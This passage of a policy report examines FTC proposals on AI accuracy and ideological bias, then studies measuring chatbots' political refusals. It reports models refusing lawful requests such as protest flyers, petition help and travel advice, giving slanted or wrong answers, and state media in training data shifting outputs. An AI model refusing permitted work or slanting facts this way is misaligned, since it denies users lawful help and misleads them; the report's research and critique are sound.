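Disclosure is therefore central. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a line in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing obscures, may not be enough. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) adds that the further a chatbot departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Arnold & Porter also notes that it is unclear whether a company could simply tell users that it designs its outputs to comply with the law.

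The evidence about what consumers expect is weak. The FTC says people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues trace this figure to a *Forbes* column about research by Anthropic, in which 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered. People who don't check an answer may be busy or may not care much about it, so the figure is poor evidence of whether they expect political neutrality.

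The FTC does not seem to have adopted the statement. Its two commissioners voted to publish it for comment, the comment period closed on 31 July, and the official record still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. That autumn, the agency confirmed its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, which concern possible consumer protection violations and safety incidents.

Even a final policy statement would create no new legal duties. It would tell companies how the FTC reads an existing law, and a court would still have to agree. Companies may react anyway. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) already suggests that they consider whether their public claims about accuracy fit their models' objectives.

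### The attack on Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of a state law that could lead companies to deceive their users is Colorado's. The state replaced its original AI act in May 2026, after xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the case. The new act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that it excludes systems not intended for such uses. The act therefore does not cover a chatbot's opinion of a president.

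The FTC fears that developers who could be liable for discriminatory results will secretly distort accurate outputs to even out those results. In its July press release, the FTC (2026) says the state appears to be coercing companies into advancing the state's "ideological objectives". It argues that federal law overrides a state law where the two conflict.

State law and Section 5 of the FTC Act do not seem to conflict much. Moriarty (2026), who advised the FTC under its previous chair, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that a company could obey both by telling users what it had changed. He also notes that the FTC never names a state law that conflicts with Section 5. Months earlier, TechFreedom (2026) had told the agency that nothing in Section 5's wording overrides state law.

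The FTC does not accept compliance with another government's law as an excuse for deceiving users. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, used similar reasoning in August 2025 when he warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy European or British law might violate Section 5. If a developer quietly made its chatbot more cautious about immigration because of the Digital Services Act, and the change also affected American users, the FTC could use this theory against it.

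### Can the FTC police hidden bias without judging politics?

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The critics included conservative, libertarian and progressive groups, but America First Legal, founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the agency to adopt the statement "in full". It argued that leading models treat liberal values as neutral truths, which a reasonable consumer would not expect from products advertised as useful and reliable.

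Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth, so any paper that secretly puts ideology first must change its editing or print a warning. Few Americans would call that consumer protection. The groups also object that the FTC's examples, such as "so-called 'equity'", come from one side of politics, and they doubt that the FTC can judge facts neutrally. The Trump White House still maintains that the 2020 election was stolen, so the FTC's political superiors could reject an "accurate" answer about it.

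Szóka and colleagues at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argue that the FTC may police advertising claims, but that a chatbot's answers are mostly not advertising. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself. They also say phrases like "truth-seeking", which xAI uses for Grok, are too vague to prove false. Courts call such claims puffery and generally do not treat them as deception.

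The libertarian Cato Institute partly agrees with the FTC. In *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) think that laws like Colorado's interfere with developers' speech, but fear that the FTC would do the same. They argue that no chatbot can meet everyone's expectations, because Americans disagree about race, guns and elections. Companies would probably follow the preferences of whichever administration was in power. A future FTC could decide that a chatbot sceptical of gender identity was deceptive.

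Disclosure does not satisfy these critics. The government can require companies to state plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, but TechFreedom and the digital rights groups both argue that it cannot make a company declare that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy. A developer that trains its model to avoid racial stereotypes, for example, probably believes this makes the answers more accurate. The digital rights groups suggest that requiring companies to publish system prompts might be lawful, because the text already exists and nobody has to characterise it.

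The FTC's best answer is that its theory concerns what companies say about their chatbots, not what the chatbots say. Moriarty is critical of the draft but reads it as letting a company make its chatbot as left-wing as it likes, provided the company does not claim or imply otherwise. Arnold & Porter expects the agency to make a similar argument in court, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

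This answer works for the first case in the table. If a company says it gives its chatbot no political instructions but the system prompt contains some, the FTC can prove deception by comparing the statement with the prompt, without deciding which party is right. Even the digital rights groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply if a company secretly builds something different from what it advertises.

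It works much less well for the second case, which is the draft's main concern. If every promise of a helpful chatbot implies a promise of neutrality, the FTC must decide which answers are ideological to show that a company broke that promise. The agency admits in a footnote that the exact line "may be difficult to draw". As Szóka and colleagues put it, the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy, and *Moody* is a serious obstacle to that.

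CyberScoop found that Anthropic appears more than half a dozen times in the footnotes of the FTC's draft, often as an example of the bias the agency wants to stop. The draft mentions Grok only once, in a quotation from an advertisement, although xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has publicly acknowledged intervening when Grok's answers displeased him. Undisclosed changes to Grok's political answers would be among the clearest test cases for this theory. If the FTC pursued other companies and ignored Grok, a court could reasonably suspect that it was punishing companies for their viewpoints.

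### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched a chatbot at America.gov to help people find federal information and services. When asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome" and that Joe Biden had won. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot and welcomed "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

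By the next day, the chatbot's answer to the same question about fraud had changed to "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." But it still cited official price data to contradict Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

Nobody has publicly established who made the change, or whether anyone ordered it for political reasons. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. The speed of the change and the stock wording suggest a new instruction or filter, not retraining. The chatbot still answered a question about inflation, which suggests that the instruction or filter was narrow. It could have come from a political appointee, or from a contractor who thought a service for finding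 federal benefits should stay out of election disputes. Chatbot answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a few exchanges aren't enough to rule out chance.

The First Amendment probably does not forbid the refusal, whoever was responsible for it. When the government speaks for itself, it can choose its message, and it has no general duty to run a chatbot that discusses elections. People who want to know who won in 2020 can ask a private chatbot or read the official results. They would have much less choice if officials pressed private developers to make their chatbots refuse too, which is the kind of pressure *Vullo* limits.

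The refusal is harder to reconcile with the administration's own purchasing rules. If an agency bought the model behind America.gov, Vought's guidance requires the model to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. Whether federal officials found widespread fraud in 2020 is a factual question, and the chatbot had answered it correctly the day before.

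## Do one country's restrictions reach users in another?

A Turkish blocking order or an Indian takedown notice has no legal force in Australia. But most developers offer the same few models everywhere, so a model that avoids criticising one country's leaders may do so for users in every country. Four studies published in 2026 give good evidence that this happens, especially with China, but much weaker evidence of why. None of them tested whether Indian notices, European risk rules or American purchasing conditions have changed answers in other countries.

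### Criticising a leader from abroad

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent ten models the same seven requests about each of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising authority, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. For each place the Board chose four targets, such as a leader by name, the leader's office, a ruling party and the government in general. It sent every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and collected 13,524 responses.

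Two of the requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these when the target was in a permissive jurisdiction and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. The figure for China was 45%, according to Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026). After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten places, and anything from about 3 to 27 times would fit the data.

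The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
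| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Based on the overall averages, the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two-thirds of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions and more than 40% of those about permissive ones. They seem to have tended to avoid political material in general. The two Gemini models' results are harder to explain. Both models come from the same company and generation, yet one refused nothing and the other refused 30% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions, which would be odd if Google had a single policy on criticism of foreign leaders.

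Refusals to write against individual leaders match local law only loosely. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer against King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia and four out of five against the king of Thailand, and it nearly always mentioned laws against insulting monarchs. But Gemini and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, even though Turkey has a law against insulting the president. A model following a rule to respect such laws abroad should have refused those requests too.

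Taiwan is the clearest exception. It protects criticism of its government, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. The two Claude models showed the biggest effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan but only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. (The Oversight Board's table of these figures seems to mislabel the rows for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, which contradict the report's text, but the Claude rows are consistent with it.) Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything near China's dispute with Taiwan as sensitive, but the Board did not test this.

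Three further requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The models refused these 41% of the time for both groups of places. They also refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, at about the same rate for both groups. So although the models were less willing to write critical material about restrictive countries, they did not avoid those countries' politics altogether.

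When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick's answers show how both can be true. Whenever it answered, it said that users should not support the restrictive governments, nearly always citing human rights. It also advised against protesting in all five countries. Across all the models, 57% of the answers against protesting in a restrictive jurisdiction mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive ones.

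All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave on Chinese authorities were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. R1 took the favourable side only 2% of the time when the question was about Turkey, so it did not simply favour strong governments.

When models refused a flyer, they gave reasons including local law, the user's safety, "political activism" and supposed bans on criticising any leader. As noted earlier, they did not apply those bans consistently.

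In this study, the Oversight Board used a single English wording for each request, and its two groups of countries differ in much besides their speech laws, including how dangerous it is to protest. So although the association is strong, it does not show that the laws caused the refusals. Developers have since replaced the models the Board tested, so the percentages describe chatbots as they were in early 2026.

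### Changing only the country

Liu and colleagues dealt with the first problem by writing three versions of each request that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in invented towns. In each request, "an ordinary citizen" wanted help with something lawful and peaceful concerning one of 18 policies, such as pension reform or press registration. The models were mostly newer than the Board's and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6.

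| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

When researchers asked Kimi for help with a petition in a Canadian city, it offered a practical framework for organising it, but when they changed the location to Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. The requests were in English, so the result matters to people outside China.

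The researchers also varied what the citizen wanted to do. Half the requests were for help organising other people, for example in a petition, strike or sit-in. The other half were for research and writing one person could do alone, such as an opinion article. Independently of that, half the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it.

Among the Chinese-developed models, a request to organise raised refusals more than criticism of the government did. The models refused 59.7% of requests to organise and 32.6% of requests to write, a difference of 27 percentage points. Their refusal rate was 15 points higher for requests opposing the government than for those supporting it. They refused to help people rally for a policy more often than they refused to help someone write against one. For events such as a charity book drive, requests to organise raised refusals by only 8 points,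 so organising alone does not explain the pattern.

Liu and colleagues compare their results with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. The chatbots also refused requests that involved organising more often than other requests, but they still refused 42% of requests for critical writing that involved none. When the researchers asked three of the same models to label such requests instead of carrying them out, the models correctly identified them as not mobilising anyone about 95% of the time, so the refusals were not due to a failure to tell the difference.

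The American-developed models also treated China as a special case, so Chinese regulation cannot be the only explanation. But their refusals were narrower. The published averages imply that they refused around 45% of requests to organise something in China and about 1% of requests to write something alone. They refused about two-thirds of the organising requests that aimed to oppose the Chinese government and just under a quarter of those that aimed to support it.

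The Chinese-developed models refused a much broader range of requests. Their 86.1% refusal rate is an average over four equally large sets of requests. Even if they refused every request in the other three sets, they must have refused at least 44% in the mildest set, which asked for solo research and writing in support of a Chinese government policy.

The evidence from changing one country name within the same model is much stronger than the evidence for a simpler claim, that Chinese-developed models are unusually strict about politics rather than strict in general. The researchers compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But when they shuffled the nationality labels at random, a result at least that large came up about a quarter of the time,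 and the gap disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect as in English, but naming China had a much smaller one. The Chinese-developed models also deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. An English speaker abroad was therefore more likely than someone using Chinese to notice that the model was declining to help.

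### Missing facts and slanted answers

Pan and Xu studied chatbots' answers to factual questions, where missing information is harder to notice than when a chatbot refuses to write a flyer. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for each model. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

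When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. When the Chinese-developed models did answer, their replies were shorter on average.

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the developer's location made much more difference than the language. A student in Canada who asks in English about an imprisoned dissident can therefore expect a Chinese-developed model to refuse more often than an American one. Wrong answers could do more harm than refusals, because someone who knows nothing about the dissident has no reason to doubt them.

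The effect can also reach people with no interest in politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may be the reason.

Most of the models in that study date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. But Liu and colleagues still found refusals in much newer Chinese-developed models.

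American models can also pass on a foreign government's influence through their training data. Waight and colleagues showed that Chinese state media in the training data could shift a model's answers. They then looked for the same effect in commercial chatbots by asking identical questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time.

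In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define "democracy".

The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. The less free a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured the people in power, relative to answers in English. The researchers wrote in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, that companies had essentially retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared. So they repeated the analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and the findings held.

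This kind of influence depends on the user's language rather than their location. Someone in California who writes in Vietnamese may get an answer that reflects Vietnam's press restrictions, while a tourist in Hanoi who writes in English mostly does not. Writing in English is not complete protection, though, because Chinese state media in the training experiment also shifted answers in other languages, most of all in those with similar writing systems.

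The governments may not have intended these effects. The researchers say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots. But a government that censors newspapers to control what its own citizens read also changes the text available for training chatbots, which affects the answers foreign users get.

### Why do the models do this?

The four plausible causes are training data, caution about users' safety, fear of liability, and deliberate rules. More than one probably contributes, and the mixture seems to differ between American and Chinese developers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* shows why such causes are hard to separate. A developer's region affects its training data, the languages its model supports and its moderation policies all at once, and outsiders cannot easily look inside the model to isolate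 the effect of each.

The best causal evidence is for training data, because Waight and colleagues changed the data and watched the answers change. Their experiment measured how favourable the answers were, not how often the model refused, but training data could also cause refusals. A model trained on many news reports of Thais imprisoned for insulting the king may associate criticism of him with danger and illegality, even if nobody at the company thought about Thailand. That would fit Gemini 3 Pro's remarks about lèse-majesté. The Oversight Board suspects that weak associations of this kind explain some of the smaller differences, and that post-training explains the more consistent ones.

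Caution about users' safety explains the American models' behaviour well. They refused to help organise people in China but almost never refused to help someone write alone, and they were most likely to refuse when the activity opposed the government, which is when an organiser would be in most danger. Caution would also explain Llama's advice neither to support nor to protest against repressive governments. Developers train models to avoid contributing to physical harm, and this training may also affect their responses about protests. Safety is a poor explanation for the Chinese-developed models' behaviour, because writing an article in support of government policy doesn't put the user in danger.

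Fear of liability explains the Chinese pattern better, because collateral censorship can extend to anything that resembles a sensitive request, including praise. It works less well as an explanation for American companies. Most of their chatbots are not available in mainland China, so Chinese regulators have little power over them. Turkey has blocked a chatbot's posts about Erdoğan, yet two American models still wrote every requested flyer against him.

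Deliberate rules almost certainly explain part of how Chinese-developed models behave, because developers must test how reliably their chatbots refuse political questions before releasing them to the public in China. Pan and Xu add two pieces of evidence. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse or more timid overall. The version of ChatGLM they tested, released before China's rules took effect in August 2023, also refused far less than the three later models. This comparison is only suggestive because it rests on one model with academic origins.

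No public evidence suggests that American developers have a rule against criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman. A more general rule could still have that effect. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek all tell their users not to break local laws. If a company trained its model to support those terms, the model might apply Thai law to a request about Thailand without checking whether the user was there.

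The designs differ in how much they can separate.

| Study | What it can test | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Whether refusals vary with the place and the kind of request | All four causes |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether one model reacts to the country, to organising or to criticism | Training data, liability and rules; safety only in part |
| Pan and Xu | Whether the gap persists in English and on milder topics | Liability and rules |
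| Waight and colleagues | Whether adding state media to the training data changes answers | Causes of refusal, which the experiment did not measure |

None of the study designs here distinguishes the effects of liability from those of deliberate rules, and outside tests may never do so. If a company writes a rule because it fears punishment, the model behaves as it would if the company had written the same rule for another reason. Internal documents would be better evidence of the company's motive than more questions to the chatbot.

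Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish safety refusals from censorship more directly. They collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half derived from tweets that X had removed or withheld. They then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about them. They count a refusal here as censorship, because the harmful or provocative part of the request is gone. Most of the seven models they tested refused some of these reduced prompts.

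The idea is useful, but the test is rough. A model can say it is able to discuss Tibet and then decline every real question about it, so the method may miss some censorship. It may also count a refusal as censorship when the model is being overcautious about a topic involving violence. A better test of whether safety concerns explain a refusal would keep the request the same and change only the user's circumstances, for example by stating that the user lives in Australia.

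### What travels with the model

How far a restriction reaches depends partly on whether the developer trains it into the model's weights or applies it with a separate filter. If a Chinese company trains its open-weight model to avoid discussing a banned protest, a business in Brazil that downloads the model gets the same refusals, because they come from the weights the model needs to run. If the company instead uses a filter on its own servers, the downloaded model doesn't include the filter and discusses the protest freely.

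The Oversight Board's tests give the clearest evidence that some restrictions are in the models' weights. The Board ran two DeepSeek models and Llama 4 Maverick on Google's servers with Google's content filters switched off, so DeepSeek's filters in China could not have caused any refusals. All three models still refused to produce 30% or more of the critical material about restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 7% or less of the critical material about permissive ones.

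Liu and colleagues mostly tested models through their developers' services, and when a service blocked a request, as Qwen's sometimes did, they counted it as a refusal. Some of the very large effect of naming China may come from these services' filters, which would not apply to a copy of the model run elsewhere. The two open-weight models they tested refused 15 percentage points more often when the request concerned China, compared with 62 points for the four Chinese-developed models. This difference might mean that filters cause much of the effect, but the two open-weight models are also smaller and older, and Meta made one of them.

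The Great Wall refusal could also affect businesses abroad. A European travel company that pays DeepSeek for access to its model could pass the refusal on to customers, whether it came from the weights or a filter. If the company ran the model on its own computers, it would avoid the filter but not a restriction in the weights. In either case, customers would probably think the travel app was faulty rather than suspect political censorship, since they wouldn't be told which model it used.

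Restrictions trained into a model's weights also reach users abroad when the developer keeps the weights private. Customers in many countries build products on the same Claude and Gemini weights, which Anthropic and Google do not publish. A bank in Chile and a charity in Norway that use the same version of Claude get the same reluctance to criticise a Saudi prince, unless Anthropic adjusts the system prompt or the customers can override the reluctance with their own prompt. A filter that applies only to users in Saudi Arabia would affect neither customer.

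### The protester in Brisbane

The Oversight Board illustrates its concern with the example of people in Brisbane, Australia, who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. Their protest is legal there, but a chatbot might be less likely to help them make a flyer. The best defence of such a refusal is that the model cannot identify the user, and the same request could come from someone in Riyadh, where the flyer might lead to an arrest.

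The Board's experiment does not quite test the Brisbane case. Its flyer request began with "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country whose leader the flyer would attack. The requests came from an Australian internet address, but a model reached through a programming interface normally receives only the text. Claude or Gemini could reasonably have treated the request as coming from someone about to protest in Saudi Arabia. A user who mentioned Brisbane might have got the flyer. The requests from Liu and colleagues have the same limitation, because they placed the petition or sit-in inside China.

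That only partly explains the models' caution, because the limerick request mentioned no protest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions. Half of the requests were for flyers, so even if it refused every flyer, it must have refused at least about 17% of the limericks. A limerick about a king can be a crime in Thailand, but when a user asks for one in English and doesn't mention living there, the model has little reason to assume that the user could be prosecuted.

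Refusing to help the protester in Brisbane does some harm and almost no good. Australian police will not arrest anyone for calling Xi Jinping a dictator. Officials could punish some exiles' relatives at home, but those exiles know about the danger and can judge it much better than a chatbot can.

The defence is stronger for the person in Riyadh, though even there it supports a warning more than a refusal. Most of the danger comes from handing out the flyer, and an experienced activist can write one without help. Someone who doesn't know the law, such as a foreign student, needs to hear that the flyer could lead to prison. The model could say so and let the student decide, or ask where the protest will be before writing anything. Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it couldn't help. A student who got that reply could write the flyer alone and still not know about the law.

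## What can a developer do when one model must serve many countries?

Thai law punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison. Suppose Thailand orders a chatbot's developer to stop it from producing criticism of the king, and people in Bangkok, Brisbane and Berlin then each ask it, in English, for a protest flyer against King Vajiralongkorn. The flyer could lead to a prison sentence in Bangkok. It is legal in Brisbane, and also in Berlin because Germany abolished its special law against insulting foreign heads of state at the start of 2018.

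Even without an order, the response depends on the model. When the Oversight Board requested this flyer in March 2026, testing from Australia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick refused all five times, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote it every time. The Board did not vary the user's location, so the table below is based on reasoning rather than test results. It shows who should get the flyer under each of the developer's six options, if the option works as intended and the model would not otherwise refuse.

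| What the developer does | Where it acts | Bangkok | Brisbane | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the strictest rule everywhere | Post-training | No | No | No |
| Declines political requests everywhere | Post-training, or an output filter for all users | No | No | No |
| Adds a filter or instructions for Thailand | Output filter or system prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trains a separate Thai version | Post-training of a second model | No | Yes | Yes |
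| Contests or ignores the order | Nowhere | Yes, unless Thailand blocks the service | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves Thailand | Blocking by location | No | Yes | Yes |

### The same rule for everyone

A developer that applies Thailand's rule everywhere trains its model to refuse to criticise the king, whoever asks. This costs little to run because the developer needs only one model and doesn't have to know where users are. The restriction therefore still applies when people travel or use virtual private networks (VPNs), which route their traffic through another country. It also applies to businesses that rent the model.

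Applying the strictest country's rule everywhere is simple, but it denies people in Brisbane and Berlin lawful help because of a law they had no say in. It also gives Thailand more than its own courts could enforce, which gives other governments a reason to make similar demands. After several such demands, some may conflict, leaving no single strictest rule to follow. For example, a chatbot fails China's standard if it refuses too many questions about the country's history, while American purchasing rules require historical accuracy. A model therefore cannot satisfy both governments on the famine of 1959 to 1961 just by being more cautious.

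The users probably wouldn't learn the real reason for the refusal either, because a model's own explanation is unreliable.

A developer can decline all political requests, which at least treats every leader alike in theory. Google's early handling of Gemini came close to this. CNBC's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* reported that Google's election limits of March 2024 applied in the United States as well as India. Android Authority later tested two Gemini 2.0 models and was surprised that Gemini wouldn't answer even the simplest political questions.

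The difficulty is deciding what counts as political. 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* found that Gemini would answer "where is Israel?" but not "where is Palestine?" A filter based on names could be just as uneven with the flyer, blocking a request about "Vajiralongkorn" but missing one about "Rama X", who is the same king. Gemini's preset reply in India made the refusal obvious but didn't explain it.

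Google has since loosened these limits. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were all beginning to answer more questions about the American midterm elections. It also describes a study in which nearly a third of the chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, so caution about registration deadlines is reasonable. That reason doesn't apply to the flyer, which mostly expresses an opinion.

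Google's published guidance now favours answering. *Our approach to the Gemini app* says Gemini should write a letter in favour of lower taxes if a user asks for one, and offer a range of views if a user asks for its opinion. *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists outputs to avoid, such as graphic violence and harassment, but has no rule about leaders, elections or criticism of governments. Neither document explains why Gemini 3 Pro usually refused to write a protest flyer against the Thai king, unless Google counts such a flyer as a "malicious attack" on an individual.

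### A filter for one country

The operator of a chat app can usually infer a user's country from their internet address. If the address is Thai, the operator can add an instruction to the system prompt or check the answer with an extra filter. Users in other countries won't notice the change. The developer has to pay somebody who knows Thai law to write the rule and keep it up to date, then do the same for every other country that makes a demand.

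Forbidden requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than forbidden ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose people in Thailand send 5 million requests a day, and 200 of them seek insults to the king. A filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of the rest. It blocks 190 forbidden requests and about 500 harmless ones, such as questions for a school essay on the monarchy. Nearly three-quarters of the requests it blocks are harmless, even though the filter is right more than 99.9% of the time.

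Location is also a poor guide to who is asking:

- With a VPN, the person in Bangkok can appear to be in Berlin and get the flyer.
- A Berliner on holiday in Bangkok loses it, even if the protest is in Berlin.
- If the developer uses language as a stand-in for location, a Thai student who writes in Thai from Brisbane gets a refusal. The person in Bangkok wrote in English and gets the flyer.
- If a business in Singapore rents the model for a writing app, the developer may see only requests from the app's server. Only the business can tell its users in Bangkok from those in Berlin, and it may have no reason to try.

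Answers that differ by country are hard to interpret, as an episode in October 2026 shows. AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections, but told people who asked about 2020 to consult official records. On the same day, the separate Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden, according to *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026).

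Google's AI Mode seemed to refuse to name the winner of the 2020 election only for American users. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) describes tests in which Ars Technica got direct answers through VPNs in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. A Fast Company journalist in the UK also got Biden as the answer, until she switched her VPN to the United States.

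Google blamed a "technical gap" for its AI's refusal to say who won the 2020 election. It said its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent races and historical records for older ones, and that the check had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. Bickerton (2026) confirmed in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that AI Mode was naming Biden by the next day.

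The explanation is plausible. A political instruction about 2020 would not obviously affect Senate races two years later, and Google may run its election checks only in the United States. But Google didn't explain the VPN results, and many people suspected it of deferring to Trump, who still denies that he lost. As Molloy points out, nobody outside the company can tell a fault from a policy. It would have helped if AI Mode had said that it couldn't verify the result.

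OpenAI has made the most specific promises about such cases. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that when ChatGPT leaves something out for legal reasons, each affected response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The person in Bangkok should therefore see a notice that mentions Thai law. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Together, these commitments seem to allow an instruction to refuse the flyer openly but rule out one to tell users that every Thai loves the king.

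Adapting a model to each country is harder when the changes affect facts. OpenAI says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may affect its language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Yet an account of Thai politics that omits the arrests of the king's critics has a different balance, even if it comes with a notice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rulebook for how its models should behave, says localisation must not override the more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI last announced changes to the rulebook in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no changes concerning local law.

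### A separate national version

A developer can also give a second copy of its model extra post-training for one country. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI was working on something like this for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. The Emirati government would use this version, which would reportedly be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. A single unnamed source who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

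Post-training costs far less than building a national model from scratch, but the developer would probably have to repeat the work and the safety tests for each new model and each country. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase of its partner-country programme, though these need not all involve a separate chatbot.

A version like this can slant its answers as well as refuse requests. A Thai official who asked for the flyer might get a text praising the king, with no sign that anyone had chosen that view. The restriction also applies wherever the product is used, so the official would get the same answer on a trip to Berlin. Because the new behaviour is in the weights, it could also affect subjects that neither the developer nor the government had in mind, such as peaceful protest in general.

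OpenAI's promises are weaker here. It commits to notices and factual balance in products it offers directly to consumers, which may not include a chatbot for a government's own staff. Its red lines for all uses rule out manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes", but it is unclear whether refusing to write a protest flyer counts as erosion.

Some localisation is harmless, such as OpenAI's pilot in Estonia, which adapts ChatGPT to the curriculum and teaching methods of local schools. Under the Emirati plan, OpenAI intends to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the Emirates, with notices where local law restricts an answer. This is a useful safeguard because people with access to both versions could compare them. If Thailand demanded that its national version replace the global one, people there would lose that safeguard.

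### Fighting the order or leaving

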